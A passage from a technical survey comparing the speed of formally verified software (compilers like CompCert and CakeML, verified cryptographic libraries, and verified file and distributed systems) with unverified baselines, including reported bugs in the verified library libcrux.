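The checker runs both versions with symbols in place of numbers. Each ends with r2 = (a × b) + c and r3 = a − b. The versions leave different values in r1 and r4, but nothing later uses those registers, so the checker accepts the new order. It would also let the scheduler delay a division until after a conditional exit, but not move one ahead of the exit, because the program might then divide by zero in a case where the original would already have exited.

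Such a checker must be simple enough to prove correct, so it may reject some correct code. It also has to run every time someone compiles a program. Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, compared the two approaches by having Claude Code write the same three simple optimisations twice, once with a full proof and once with a checker. The full proofs took roughly ten times the effort. On the largest of 24 test programs, checking took 93% of the time needed for constant propagation, one of the three optimisations. Yet the fully proved version took almost ten times as long as the optimiser and checker together, because the agent had chosen slower algorithms that were easier to prove. On the smallest program, the proved version was nearly three times as fast. These differences affect only compile time, and the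 finished programs contain no checks.

Translation validation can also check the output of an ordinary compiler from outside, as it does for seL4. Monniaux and Six doubt that this approach generalises. The tool has to be tuned to the compiler, some optimisations may defeat its heuristics, and by 2021 nobody had applied it to a program other than seL4.

The seL4 developers tried CompCert. Monniaux and Six report that the kernel it produced was too slow, and a forum post, *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*, confirms that performance got worse. Neither gives a figure, but a loss like the 26% on small x86 programs would alone have exceeded the project's original 10% target. The post adds that CompCert would not have completed the chain of proofs anyway, because its proof uses a different logic from seL4's Isabelle proofs and the developers could not be certain that both made the same assumptions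 about C. For seL4, checking GCC's output gave faster code and a stronger guarantee.

### A slow routine in nuclear control software

Sometimes the slow code comes from an unverified part of the compiler. The French company Framatome uses CompCert for its reactor protection systems. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, found that much of the code in these programs copies signals, each stored in its own small structure. CompCert treated each copy as a single operation that it could not optimise, and unverified code expanded it into instructions at the end of compilation.

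They changed Chamois so that it merges copies of neighbouring structures and moves more bytes per instruction. An unproved optimiser proposes the mergers, a proved checker accepts or rejects them, and a proved pass now does most of the expansion. On 82 control processors, the functions that bring in the input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average. Sorting the variables so that more copies became neighbours raised this to 1.90. The change to Chamois also reduced the amount of code that users have to trust. Framatome still has practical and administrative work to do before its plants can use it.

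### When the rules forbid optimisation

GCC at -O2 may be the wrong baseline for aircraft software. *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* (2011), by Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, describes how Airbus compiled its flight control programs. Certification rules require engineers to verify the machine code as well as the source. The programs combine many instances of a limited set of building blocks, such as filters and additions. If the compiler turns each kind of block into one of a few fixed patterns, engineers can test the patterns once. Optimisation would mix the blocks together and produce too many patterns to test, so Airbus kept it off.

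This made the code slow. An addition loaded two numbers from memory, added them and stored the sum, even when the next block needed that sum immediately. CompCert could often keep all three numbers in registers, so only the addition instruction remained.

The team measured worst-case execution time, an upper limit on running time that an analysis tool computes for each piece of code on a given processor. They used about 2,500 files and the MPC755, a PowerPC chip. Flight software must meet its deadlines even in the worst case, so this limit matters more than average speed.

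| Compiler setting | Worst-case time | Reads from cache | Writes to cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual compiler, no optimisation | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Usual compiler, optimised except for register allocation | −0.5% | +19.9% | +23.4% |
| CompCert | −12.0% | −76.4% | −65.1% |
| Usual compiler, fully optimised | −18.4% | −81.8% | −76.6% |

The verified compiler's limit was 12% lower than the commercial compiler's at the setting Airbus used, but about 8% higher than the commercial compiler's with all optimizations on. Nearly all the benefit came from register allocation. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (2012), a larger follow-up by Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues covering about 3,600 files, reports an average reduction of 10.6% per task. Code that spends its time waiting for sensors and other hardware gained little.

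AbsInt reports similar cases from its customers. The engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen computed a processor load about 28% lower with CompCert than with its conventional compiler. AbsInt's *User Story* describes a flight control computer at the Technical University of Munich. Its software, compiled by GCC without optimisation, was running out of processor time as it gained features. The Airbus figures make these examples believable, even though a vendor naturally picks its best ones.

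Using a proof in place of tests requires the regulator's agreement, and in civil aviation getting that agreement took much longer than taking the measurements. In March 2026, CompCert's developers announced the compiler's qualification for a new on-board computer in the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprop aircraft. For the first time, makers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for their choice of compiler. According to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, a copy of AbsInt's announcement, formal verification of the source code can now replace some of the tests on the compiled code. The qualification came 15 years after the first Airbus study, and the project team calls it "a huge effort".

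### CakeML and Axon

CakeML's proof, done in the HOL4 proof assistant, extends to lower-level code than CompCert's. It covers the machine code that the processor runs, so it doesn't rely on an unproved assembler. It also covers the runtime system, including the garbage collector, which reclaims memory that the program no longer needs. However, the theorem allows a program to stop early when it runs out of memory. The developers have also run the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, producing a machine-code compiler that the proof covers.

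The right baselines for CakeML are unverified ML compilers such as OCaml, MLton and Poly/ML, because comparing it with GCC would mix the effect of verification with the differences between ML and C. CakeML has also lacked some optimisations. In 2021, Monniaux and Six noted that it had no pass for reusing the result of a repeated calculation, whereas CompCert had at least a limited one.

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes the newest of these compilers, which also took the least time to build. Claude Code wrote and proved Axon in Lean in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. Axon compiles a small language inspired by Fortran. Its basic translation to assembly has a full proof, and its optimisations go through a proved checker. If the checker rejects an optimisation, Axon keeps the previous version of the code, which is correct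 but slower. On the 24 Livermore kernels, a set of scientific loops, Axon's optimisations made programs more than five times as fast on average. The optimised programs ran faster than unoptimised code from the Fortran compiler gfortran on all but three kernels, but took 2.18 times as long on average as gfortran's code at -O2.

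## Verified cryptographic code

Cryptographic code is easier to verify than a compiler, because a few short routines do most of the computation and engineers can prove each one correct separately. Compiler developers have to prove each optimisation correct for every program the compiler might receive. In several cases, the verified cryptographic routines are as fast as the best unverified ones.

Most of these routines do arithmetic on very large numbers, so their specifications are short and exact. Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy* gives the specification for a function that multiplies two 256-bit numbers. If memory holds a and b when the function starts, it must hold a × b at a given address when the function ends. The function may change nothing else except some registers that any function may overwrite.

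The code also has few branches. An attacker who can time a program may learn its secret key, so programmers avoid branches and memory accesses that depend on secret data, a style called constant-time. The result is often one long sequence of additions and multiplications, which is much easier to reason about than complicated loops.

The proofs are worth the effort because the code is heavily reused. The slides *Fiat Cryptography* estimate that over 95% of browsers' HTTPS connections run code from Fiat-Crypto, a single verified generator.

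Speed matters so much in cryptographic code that experts write the routines by hand in assembly, and few people are then willing to change them. In their slides for *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues quote a report about OpenSSL's multiplication code for P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. According to the report, several "doesn't overflow" comments in the code were wrong, and so was the first attempt at a fix.

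### Leaving out a carry

X25519, a common method for two computers to agree on a secret key, works with remainders modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. A 64-bit processor has to split such numbers into several words, called limbs. With five limbs of 51 bits each,

x = x₀ + 2⁵¹x₁ + 2¹⁰²x₂ + 2¹⁵³x₃ + 2²⁰⁴x₄.

Four full words would also hold the number, and multiplying would take 16 word multiplications instead of 25. But full words have no room for an overflow, so the program must pass every carry to the next word immediately. Limbs of 51 bits leave 13 bits spare in each word, so the program can add two numbers limb by limb and deal with the excess later.

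Suppose it adds two pairs of numbers and then multiplies the sums, a and b. Each limb started below 2⁵¹, so each limb of a and b is below 2⁵². Since 2²⁵⁵ = p + 19, the program can replace 2²⁵⁵ by 19 without changing the remainder. (In the same way, 100 = 97 + 3, so modulo 97 the number 512 = 5 × 100 + 12 becomes 5 × 3 + 12 = 27.) The lowest limb of the product is then

a₀b₀ + 19(a₁b₄ + a₂b₃ + a₃b₂ + a₄b₁).

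The sum is less than (1 + 4 × 19) × 2¹⁰⁴ = 77 × 2¹⁰⁴ < 2¹¹¹. The program keeps it in a 128-bit pair of words, so it cannot overflow. The other four limbs have smaller bounds, so they cannot overflow either. The program therefore needs to carry only after the multiplication, not after the additions.

The bounds allow a second optimization. Computing 19 × (a₁b₄) means multiplying a two-word number, but 19a₁ is below 2⁵⁷ and fits in one word, so (19a₁) × b₄ is faster. In the 2019 paper that introduced Fiat-Crypto, Erbsen and colleagues report that this change cut X25519 from 174,637 to 152,195 cycles, a 13% reduction.

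Programmers also take such shortcuts without proofs. A limb may then grow larger than they expected, but only on inputs so rare that random tests miss them. Each addition can double the bound on a limb's size, so 13 in a row are enough to risk an overflow.

Fiat-Crypto tracks the bounds automatically, using the same interval arithmetic as interval bound propagation in neural networks. The bounds can be too loose here as well. For example, interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of a and c in (a + b)(c + d) − ac as unrelated, so the result appears able to go below zero. The programmer can supply the equal expression ad + bc + bd. Fiat-Crypto proves that the two are equal, computes the bounds from the supplied expression, and uses the original in the program.

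### Generated code

Fiat-Crypto starts from general algorithms that its developers proved correct once in Rocq. Given a prime and a word size, it produces specialised C code with a proof. Erbsen and colleagues timed X25519 on an Intel Broadwell i7-5600U, compiling the C code with GCC 7.3.

| X25519 implementation | Language | Verified arithmetic | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| amd64-64 | Assembly | Yes | 151,586 |
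| Fiat-Crypto, improved | C | Yes | 152,195 |
| sandy2x | Assembly | No | 154,313 |
| HACL* | C | Yes | 154,982 |
| donna64 | C | No | 168,502 |
| Fiat-Crypto, basic | C | Yes | 174,637 |

The first four are within about 2% of each other, and Erbsen and colleagues wouldn't be surprised if an irrelevant change to the compiler or processor reordered them.

Fiat-Crypto did worse on P-256. Adding two points on the curve took 1,143 cycles with Intel's compiler and 1,828 with GCC. The best hand-written assembly took about 550, or 650 without some newer instructions. But OpenSSL's unverified C code needed 1,151 cycles even with the compiler that suited it best, so the twofold loss comes from using C. Compilers handle carries between full words badly. One version of GCC even translated the verified code incorrectly, which is a reminder that the C compiler belongs to the trusted computing base. (An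 earlier verified version of P-256 had been over 100 times slower than competitive code.)

Google's BoringSSL library adopted Fiat-Crypto's code for X25519 and P-256. Its developers had not thought it worthwhile to add lookup tables to their 64-bit X25519 assembly and review the changes. Instead, they used Fiat-Crypto to generate new C code and linked it to hand-written code that used the tables. The result was more than twice as fast as the old version. For P-256, they kept the unverified assembly as an option for servers, where speed is critical and operators can patch bugs quickly.

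*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) tries to recover the speed lost in compilation. It starts with a correct assembly program, randomly replaces an instruction or changes the order of instructions, and times the result on the actual processor. It keeps the change if the program is no slower. After 200,000 changes, a checker proved correct, like those in CompCert, compares the final program with Fiat-Crypto's version.

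On ten Intel and AMD machines, CryptOpt's code ran on average 1.74 times as fast as the same Fiat-Crypto routines compiled with GCC 12.1, and 1.40 times as fast as with Clang 15. For P-256 multiplication, the factors were 2.61 and 1.70. For multiplication on the larger curves Curve448 and P-521, CryptOpt's code was 2% to 3% slower than GCC's. Kuepper and colleagues suspect this is because a single change to such a long routine makes too little difference to measure. The search for all 18 routines took 20 to 40 hours per machine, and the final checks took between a fraction of a second and about five minutes each.

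The gains over hand-written assembly are much smaller. When Kuepper and colleagues put CryptOpt's routines into OpenSSL's two assembly versions of Curve25519, the cycle count for a full set of operations rose from 455,000 to 461,000 in one and fell from 530,000 to 524,000 in the other. CryptOpt's routines were thus about as fast as the expert-written ones, but didn't take experts' time to write. According to the survey *Formalization of security* (2026), a later project combined Fiat-Crypto with a similar search and made complete P-256 operations faster too.

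### Verified libraries in C and assembly

People can also write the fast code themselves and prove it correct as they go. HACL* is a library written in F*, a language whose types can express specifications. A tool translates the library to C, and Firefox and Linux use parts of it. EverCrypt adds verified assembly for particular processors.

An earlier verified version of AES-GCM, the encryption method behind most secure web traffic, was six times slower than OpenSSL's because it lacked optimisations that nobody had yet verified. EverCrypt's developers ported OpenSSL's own algorithm instead of designing a simpler one. Its main loop has over 250 instructions, handles six blocks of data at once and interleaves encryption with the calculation that detects tampering. The version they proved correct matched or beat OpenSSL's speed on an Intel Core i9-9900K.

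EverCrypt's X25519 took 113,614 cycles on an Intel Kaby Lake processor, compared with 118,604 for OpenSSL and 115,122 for the fastest unverified code that EverCrypt's developers tested. That unverified code had earlier contained serious arithmetic bugs, which people found by comparing it with HACL* and Fiat-Crypto.

In a more realistic test, the developers downloaded a large file with picoquic, a program that normally uses OpenSSL. Switching to EverCrypt raised the speed from 125.2 to 129.6 MB/s with AES-GCM, but lowered it by 7%, from 90.9 to 84.3 MB/s, with the alternative method ChaCha20-Poly1305.

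Jasmin is a programming language that gives control over nearly every machine instruction but still has C-like loops. Its compiler has a proof in Rocq. *The Last Mile* (2019) presents fast Jasmin code for ChaCha20 and Poly1305, the two halves of ChaCha20-Poly1305. EverCrypt's developers joined the halves and found the result about four times slower than OpenSSL's best version on the i9-9900K. OpenSSL optimises the two halves together, while the Jasmin code ran them separately, so the slowdown reflects a missing optimisation more than any limit of the language.

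### Proofs about assembly

*Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* proves the correctness of AES-256-GCM and the hash function SHA-384 as they stood in Amazon's cryptographic library in 2021. The proof required no changes to the code, so it added no overhead.

Amazon's s2n-bignum is a collection of fast assembly routines with proofs in HOL Light, another proof assistant. Amazon Science compares new routines with the code that Amazon's library used before, measuring RSA signatures per second on Graviton2, Amazon's Arm server processor.

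| RSA key size | Before, signatures/s | After, signatures/s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 bits | 299 | 541 | 81.0% |
| 3,072 bits | 95 | 127 | 33.5% |
| 4,096 bits | 42 | 81 | 94.2% |

For two of the key sizes, the team used a multiplication method that replaces some multiplications with additions, which are about ten times faster on this chip. They also moved part of the work to the processor's vector units and rewrote a table lookup. Slides from AWS (2024) show a similar gain for Curve25519, from 6,497 to 12,868 operations per second.

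AWS's *An unexpected discovery* reports that verified code is often faster than the code it replaces, partly because a proof gives engineers the confidence to try further optimisations. That is plausible, since NWQuantum's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes a disk-encryption routine too complicated for manual review to guarantee its correctness. But the speed-ups don't measure the overhead of verification, because the engineers optimised and verified the code in the same project.

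The RSA project gave up some speed for the proof. The team also tried SLOTHY, a program that searches for a faster order of instructions, and the resulting version reached gains of 95% to 120% for 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys and 46% for 3,072-bit keys. They left it out of Amazon's library because they had trouble verifying the new order. By these figures, it would have produced roughly 8% to 13% more signatures per second than the deployed version.

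### Post-quantum code

Amazon later solved this problem for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on keys that is designed to withstand quantum computers and that the US standards agency NIST standardized in 2024. *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon* describes mlkem-native, an open-source version that the company develops with others. The proofs of its assembly code don't depend on the exact order of instructions or choice of registers, so they don't need rewriting when SLOTHY rearranges the code for a new processor.

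ML-KEM does arithmetic modulo 3,329, and implementations usually store numbers in signed 16-bit words, which hold values up to 32,767. The sum of nine numbers between 0 and 3,328 always fits, but the sum of ten might not. As with the delayed carries, fast code postpones reducing modulo 3,329 until the next operation could overflow. In mlkem-native, each C function has annotations giving the bounds it requires and the bounds it guarantees, and the tool CBMC checks that these bounds are consistent across functions.

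Amazon's library previously contained the standard's reference code in C. Switching to mlkem-native had these effects on the version with medium-sized keys, ML-KEM-768.

| Processor | Operation | Reference C, per second | mlkem-native, per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 8488C | Generate key | 30,899 | 65,146 | 2.1 |
| Intel Xeon 8488C | Encapsulate | 30,623 | 61,233 | 2.0 |
| Intel Xeon 8488C | Decapsulate | 25,141 | 51,545 | 2.1 |
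| Graviton3 | Generate key | 29,617 | 71,134 | 2.4 |
| Graviton3 | Encapsulate | 28,482 | 66,874 | 2.3 |
| Graviton3 | Decapsulate | 23,919 | 64,765 | 2.7 |

Amazon gives the last ratio as 2.3, but the numbers beside it work out to 2.7. The abstract of *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, a talk from May 2026, gives similar ranges of 2.08 to 2.78 on Graviton processors and 1.5 to 2.0 on x86. The reference code is a weak baseline because it prioritizes clarity over speed. A comparison with the fastest unverified assembly would better measure any speed lost to verification, but these figures don't include one.

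The proofs also cover different properties in different parts of the program. Kostic and Chapman's slides for the talk list 191 CBMC proofs for ML-KEM's C code, which rule out memory errors and arithmetic overflow but don't show that the code computes the right answer. Another 36 proofs in HOL Light show that the assembly routines compute the right answer and that they are constant-time, a property the earlier RSA proofs did not cover.

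### Bugs in verified libraries

The company Cryspen maintains libcrux, a Rust library that includes ML-KEM and the signature method ML-DSA. The tool hax translates the Rust code into F* for the proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs.

Nine of the bugs were in unverified code. One was a byte-order error that made decryption fail in the messaging app Signal. In another, a 32-bit message counter could wrap round to zero, causing the library to reuse a nonce, a number that must never repeat under one key. With AES-GCM, reusing a nonce lets an attacker forge messages. Two more bugs violated the ML-DSA standard's rules for checking signatures.

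The other four were in specifications and proofs. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), by Kobeissi's firm, explains three of them and refers to Cryspen as "CE Labs". ML-KEM compresses some numbers to d bits and later expands them. To expand a number y, it multiplies y by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest integer. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor, here half of 2ᵈ, before dividing. The specification instead always added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and belongs in the compression formula. With d = 1 and y = 0, it therefore gave 832 instead of 0.

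At d = 11, the specification was wrong for 640 of the 2,048 inputs, although the firm Symbolic Software claims it was wrong for every input at all five values of d it lists. The specification was still badly wrong, and had been since August 2024. The Rust code that users ran had the right formula. A second specification error left out an encryption step, but the running code was again correct.

A correct program can't match a wrong specification, so a completed proof attempt should have exposed both errors, but the build settings made F* accept the relevant modules without checking them. The third bug was a lemma stating that 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. The settings classed its module as slow to check and skipped it by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated test that turned the check on. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as fully verified.

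Cryspen's chief research scientist replied to the first reports on 12 February 2026 with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He attributes one bug to a fallback for a processor-specific instruction and another to an unverified wrapper. He calls libcrux young and unfinished, and writes that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software responded with the three bugs above. Bhargavan also writes that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. That is hard to reconcile with the false lemma, which had been in the library since March 2025 and which a working check would have rejected.

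Symbolic Software, which sells security audits, also says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted them. Bhargavan asks reviewers to be constructive and patient. He later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*. Cryspen has fixed several of the flaws, and VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* lists the corrected versions. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six Cryspen projects by April.

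HACL* has a longer and better record. Bhargavan, who worked on it, reports two specification bugs in nine years. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany about 135,000 lines of generated code. Kobeissi finds the same types of gap in Amazon's library, but credits Amazon with documenting them clearly and running its proofs automatically. For someone choosing a library, how much of the code the proofs cover and whether anyone runs them may matter more than a few per cent of speed.

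### Correct code for a weak algorithm

All these proofs show that a program computes what the standard prescribes, but not that the result is hard to break. Erbsen and colleagues leave that question out of scope. Cryptographers study it separately, usually by proving that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem assumed to be hard. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) deals with the step in between by examining whether a security property of the source program survives compilation.

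In 2023, Kuepper and colleagues generated verified arithmetic code for several fields, including the one used by SIKEp434, a former candidate for post-quantum standardisation. A year earlier, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had shown how to recover SIKEp434's secret keys in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack does not rely on arithmetic errors, so verifying the arithmetic does not prevent it.

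## Verified file systems and distributed systems

If the power fails during a write, a file system may have already overwritten part of the original data on the disk, so it can't always start again as a program encrypting a message can. It also has to serve many programs at once. Distributed systems, which spread their work over several machines, must also cope with messages that get lost, arrive late or arrive twice. The unverified systems used as baselines are also hard to match. *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System* (Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015) puts ext4, the usual Linux file system, at about 60,000 lines of code. Its developers have been tuning it and its predecessors for decades.

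### Two writes and a power failure

Suppose a program moves a file from a directory called Drafts to one called Final. The file system has to change two blocks on the disk, one for each directory. If the power fails around that time, the disk may be in any of four states.

| Removal from Drafts on disk | Addition to Final on disk | After restart |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | File is in Drafts |
| Yes | Yes | File is in Final |
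| No | Yes | File is in both |
| Yes | No | File is in neither |

The last state can occur even if the file system adds the new entry first, because drives hold recent writes in a cache and may store them in a different order. A file system can prevent this by telling the drive to flush its cache between the two writes. But a failure just after the flush would still leave the file in both directories.

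The usual solution is a log:

1. Write both new blocks to a separate area of the disk, and flush.
2. Write a commit record, and flush.
3. Copy the blocks to their proper places, and flush.
4. Erase the commit record, and flush.

After a crash, a recovery program looks for the commit record. If there isn't one, it ignores the log and the file is still in Drafts. If there is one, it repeats steps 3 and 4, and the file is in Final.

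A crash-safety proof must cover a failure at every point in this sequence. If n writes are waiting in the drive's cache, any subset of them may have reached the disk, so the proof must cover up to 2ⁿ states at each point. It must also cover a second crash during recovery, which is harmless here because copying the same blocks twice gives the same result. *SquirrelFS* (2024) notes that testers need specialised software to find crash-safety bugs, since they have to reproduce the order of writes that causes the damage. Applications that store data need the same protection, and *Scalable and Accurate Application-Level Crash-Consistency Testing via Representative Testing* (Gu, Neal and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of them don't control the drive directly.

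Every flush makes the program wait for the drive, so fast file systems flush as rarely as they can, which is risky. *Verifying a high-performance crash-safe file system using a tree specification* (Chen, Chajed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two ext4 optimisations that together could leak data from one file into another after a crash. The bug went unnoticed for six years.

### FSCQ and DFSCQ

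FSCQ, from MIT, was the first file system with a machine-checked proof of crash safety. Its developers wrote it in Rocq and translated it automatically into Haskell, a process called extraction. In 2015 they timed a small mail server running on FSCQ and on other file systems, using a 2 GHz Intel i7 with a flash drive. Every file system had to save its changes safely to the drive before each call returned. One of the others was xv6, an unverified teaching system with a simple design like FSCQ's.

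| File system | Verified | Flushes per transaction | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| ext4 | No | 2 | 64 ms |
| xv6 | No | 4 | 103 ms |
| FSCQ | Yes | 4 | 118 ms |

FSCQ took 84% longer than ext4 but only 15% longer than xv6, so the simple design it shares with xv6 accounts for 39 of the 54 extra milliseconds. Each message needed ten transactions, which meant 20 more flushes than with ext4, at about 2.8 ms each. ext4 saves flushes by leaving finished transactions in the log and copying them to their proper places only when the log fills up. The other 15 ms came mostly from FSCQ's Haskell code, which used about four times as much processor time as xv6's C code. By default, ext4 doesn't flush on every call and is much faster than it was in this test.

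Its successor DFSCQ can also delay writes until a program asks for them. This required a more complicated specification, which has to define which recent changes may be missing after a crash. The developers tested DFSCQ on a server with two Xeon processors. One test created 1,000 files, wrote 100 bytes to each and flushed each one. *Verifying a high-performance crash-safe file system using a tree specification* reports 1,618 files per second for DFSCQ and 4,977 for ext4. For large writes, DFSCQ reached 103 MB/s and ext4 reached 295 MB/s.

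These results appear to come from the faster of two SSDs. On a hard disk and on a cheaper SSD, DFSCQ came close to ext4. It created small files faster than ext4 on the cheaper SSD because it wrote one fewer block per file. The processor became the bottleneck only on the fast SSD and on a simulated disk in memory, where the developers blame Haskell for DFSCQ's slower performance.

### GoJournal and DaisyNFS

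The MIT group then stopped extracting code. GoJournal (2021) is a logging system written in Go, an ordinary compiled language, and its Rocq proof is about the Go code itself. Unlike FSCQ, it lets several threads work at once. The proof exposed a serious concurrency bug that the project's many unit tests had missed. The developers also built a file server on GoJournal that uses NFS, a protocol for accessing files on another machine. It had at least 90% of the throughput of Linux's NFS server with ext4 on several benchmarks. But most of that server was unverified, so the result mainly shows that the verified log didn't limit its throughput.

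Chajed, Tassarotti and colleagues also verified the file operations in *Verifying the DaisyNFS concurrent and crash-safe file system with sequential reasoning* (2022). Each operation in DaisyNFS runs as one transaction, which locks the data it uses until it finishes. The researchers proved once that such transactions behave as if they ran one at a time and never stopped halfway, so the proofs of the file operations could ignore crashes and other threads.

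They wrote these operations in Dafny, a language with an automatic prover, and compiled them to Go. Dafny's standard integers can grow without limit, which makes them slow, so the team used 64-bit integers and proved that they never overflow. They also modified directories and other records in place instead of copying them, although copying would have made the code simpler.

The tests compared DaisyNFS with Linux's NFS server running on ext4, configured to give the same crash guarantee. Both ran on 36 cores of an Amazon server with a fast NVMe drive. DaisyNFS roughly matched Linux when writing a 300 MB file, and did well when copying and compiling the source code of a small operating system. When repeatedly creating, saving and deleting small files, it reached about 60% of Linux's 1,897 files per second. Chajed and colleagues traced this gap to the drive, where Linux sent fewer write requests,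 all of them sequential. On a disk in memory, the two servers performed about equally.

DFSCQ had fallen behind on that kind of disk, which is good evidence that moving from Haskell to Go removed much of the processor overhead. NFS adds work on both sides, though, which may hide some of the overhead that remains. With many clients, DaisyNFS's throughput peaked at about 60% of Linux's because a single lock in GoJournal makes threads commit their writes one at a time.

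The choice of guarantee affects speed as much as the proof does. In its default mode, ext4 writes file data directly to its final location, bypassing the log. That made the large-file test 60% faster, but a crash can lose recent data.

### IronFleet and VeriBetrKV

IronFleet, a 2015 Microsoft Research project that took about 3.7 person-years, produced two verified distributed systems. IronRSL runs copies of a service on several machines and uses Paxos, a protocol that lets the machines agree on the order of requests even if some fail. IronKV is a key-value store, a simple database that looks up each value by its name. The developers wrote both in Dafny and compiled them to C#.

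IronRSL's developers tested it on three 2.13 GHz Xeon machines with a 1 Gb/s network, using requests that each added one to a counter. An unverified Paxos system written in Go had up to 2.4 times IronRSL's peak throughput. The gap was larger before the developers added batching, which lets the machines agree on many requests at once and took two to three person-months to add. IronKV reached 25% to 75% of the throughput of Redis, a popular unverified store written in C and C++, depending on the operation and the size of the values.

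The processor was the bottleneck in every test. The developers give several reasons. Data structures that change in place are hard to verify, so some of the code used slower, immutable ones. Each optimisation needed its own proof, so they made fewer in the time they had. They couldn't reuse fast unverified libraries, for example to encode messages. C# also checks at run time for errors the proof had already ruled out.

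VeriBetrKV (2020) is a verified store that keeps its data on disk and compiles from Dafny to C++. It uses a Bᵋ-tree, a structure that collects many small insertions and writes them together. In a test that loaded ten million entries from YCSB, a standard set of database workloads, using one core, 2 GiB of memory and a hard disk, VeriBetrKV handled 5,579 insertions per second. Two unverified databases ran the same test. BerkeleyDB, which is older, handled 233 per second, and RocksDB, which Facebook developed and tuned for heavy use, handled 44,670. VeriBetrKV was therefore 24 times as fast as BerkeleyDB and an eighth as fast as RocksDB, and the choice of data structure affected speed far more than the proof did.

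Much of the gap with RocksDB came from ordinary engineering problems. VeriBetrKV wasted part of its memory through fragmentation, and simulating a cache without this waste raised the rate to over 13,000 insertions per second. It also didn't compute while it waited for the disk. In a twelve-minute run, it computed for four minutes and waited for eight, so overlapping the two could have saved up to a third of the time. Lookups took about four times as long as with RocksDB, partly because VeriBetrKV usually read a whole 1.5 MiB node of the tree, while RocksDB read 4 to 8 KiB.

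### Grove and CapybaraKV

In *Grove*, Sharma, Jung and colleagues describe a 2023 library for verifying distributed systems written in Go. They used it to build vKV, a key-value store that keeps copies of its data on several servers and can replace a failed server while it runs. They compared vKV with Redis on a 2.4 GHz Xeon, using one core, 128-byte values and no extra copies of the data. Both stores had to save each change to disk before replying.

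| Test | Redis | vKV | vKV relative to Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All writes, requests per second | 99,066 | 67,360 | 68% |
| Half writes, requests per second | 107,028 | 75,174 | 70% |
| 5% writes, requests per second | 118,594 | 87,634 | 74% |
| Read latency, lightly loaded | 81 µs | 126 µs | 156% |
| Write latency, lightly loaded | 538 µs | 603 µs | 112% |

Some of this difference comes from vKV's language and design rather than its proofs. vKV is written in Go, whose memory management takes processor time, and it stores an identifier with every request so that it doesn't carry out the request again if the message is repeated. Redis doesn't do this. Redis runs mainly on one core, whereas vKV can use all eight and then handles about 460,000 requests per second with 5% writes. That comparison is unfair to Redis, because an operator could run several copies of it to use the other cores.

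Grove also made it possible to prove the safety of leases, an important optimisation. At first, every vKV read had to go through all the servers, in case one of them had out-of-date information. A lease guarantees that the set of active servers won't change for a set time, such as the next second, so one server can answer reads by itself. Proving this safe is difficult because a lease may expire after a server checks it but before it reads the data, and the servers' clocks differ slightly. With leases and 5% writes, throughput rose from 463,491 requests per second on one server to 816,252 on three.

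LeBlanc, Lorch and colleagues developed the newest of these stores, CapybaraKV, after Microsoft's Azure Storage team showed interest in a verified store (*PoWER Never Corrupts*, 2025). It is written in Rust and verified with Verus, a tool that works on the Rust code itself. It keeps its data in persistent memory, which is nearly as fast as ordinary memory but keeps its contents when the power fails.

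CapybaraKV's developers tested it on a 32-core machine with Intel's Optane memory. With one thread, it was about as fast as Viper, an unverified research store with a similar design, and much faster than versions of Redis and RocksDB adapted to persistent memory. With 16 threads, it was faster than all three. Fine-grained locks in Viper's index slowed it down, whereas CapybaraKV simply divides the data into 16 parts with one lock each.

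These baselines are less demanding than ext4 or ordinary Redis. Intel discontinued Optane in 2022, so few people had reason to keep tuning software for it. The test machine also had only one memory module, so Viper could not benefit from its optimisations for data spread over several. With its storage full, CapybaraKV took 53 seconds to start because it had to rebuild its index in memory, while the adapted RocksDB took 7 milliseconds. Viper took 75 seconds, so the delay comes from the design it shares with CapybaraKV and not from verification.

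### From extraction to Go and Rust

| System | Code that runs | Baseline | Throughput relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSCQ, 2015 | Extracted Haskell | ext4, flushing every call | 54% |
| DFSCQ, 2017 | Extracted Haskell | ext4, fast SSD | 33% to 35% |
| DaisyNFS, 2022 | Go, partly generated | ext4 over NFS | 60% to about 100% |
| IronRSL, 2015 | Generated C# | Go version of Paxos | at least 42% |
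| IronKV, 2015 | Generated C# | Redis | 25% to 75% |
| VeriBetrKV, 2020 | Generated C++ | RocksDB, insertions on hard disk | 12% |
| vKV, 2023 | Go | Redis, flushing every write | 68% to 74% |
| CapybaraKV, 2025 | Rust | Viper | about 100% or more |

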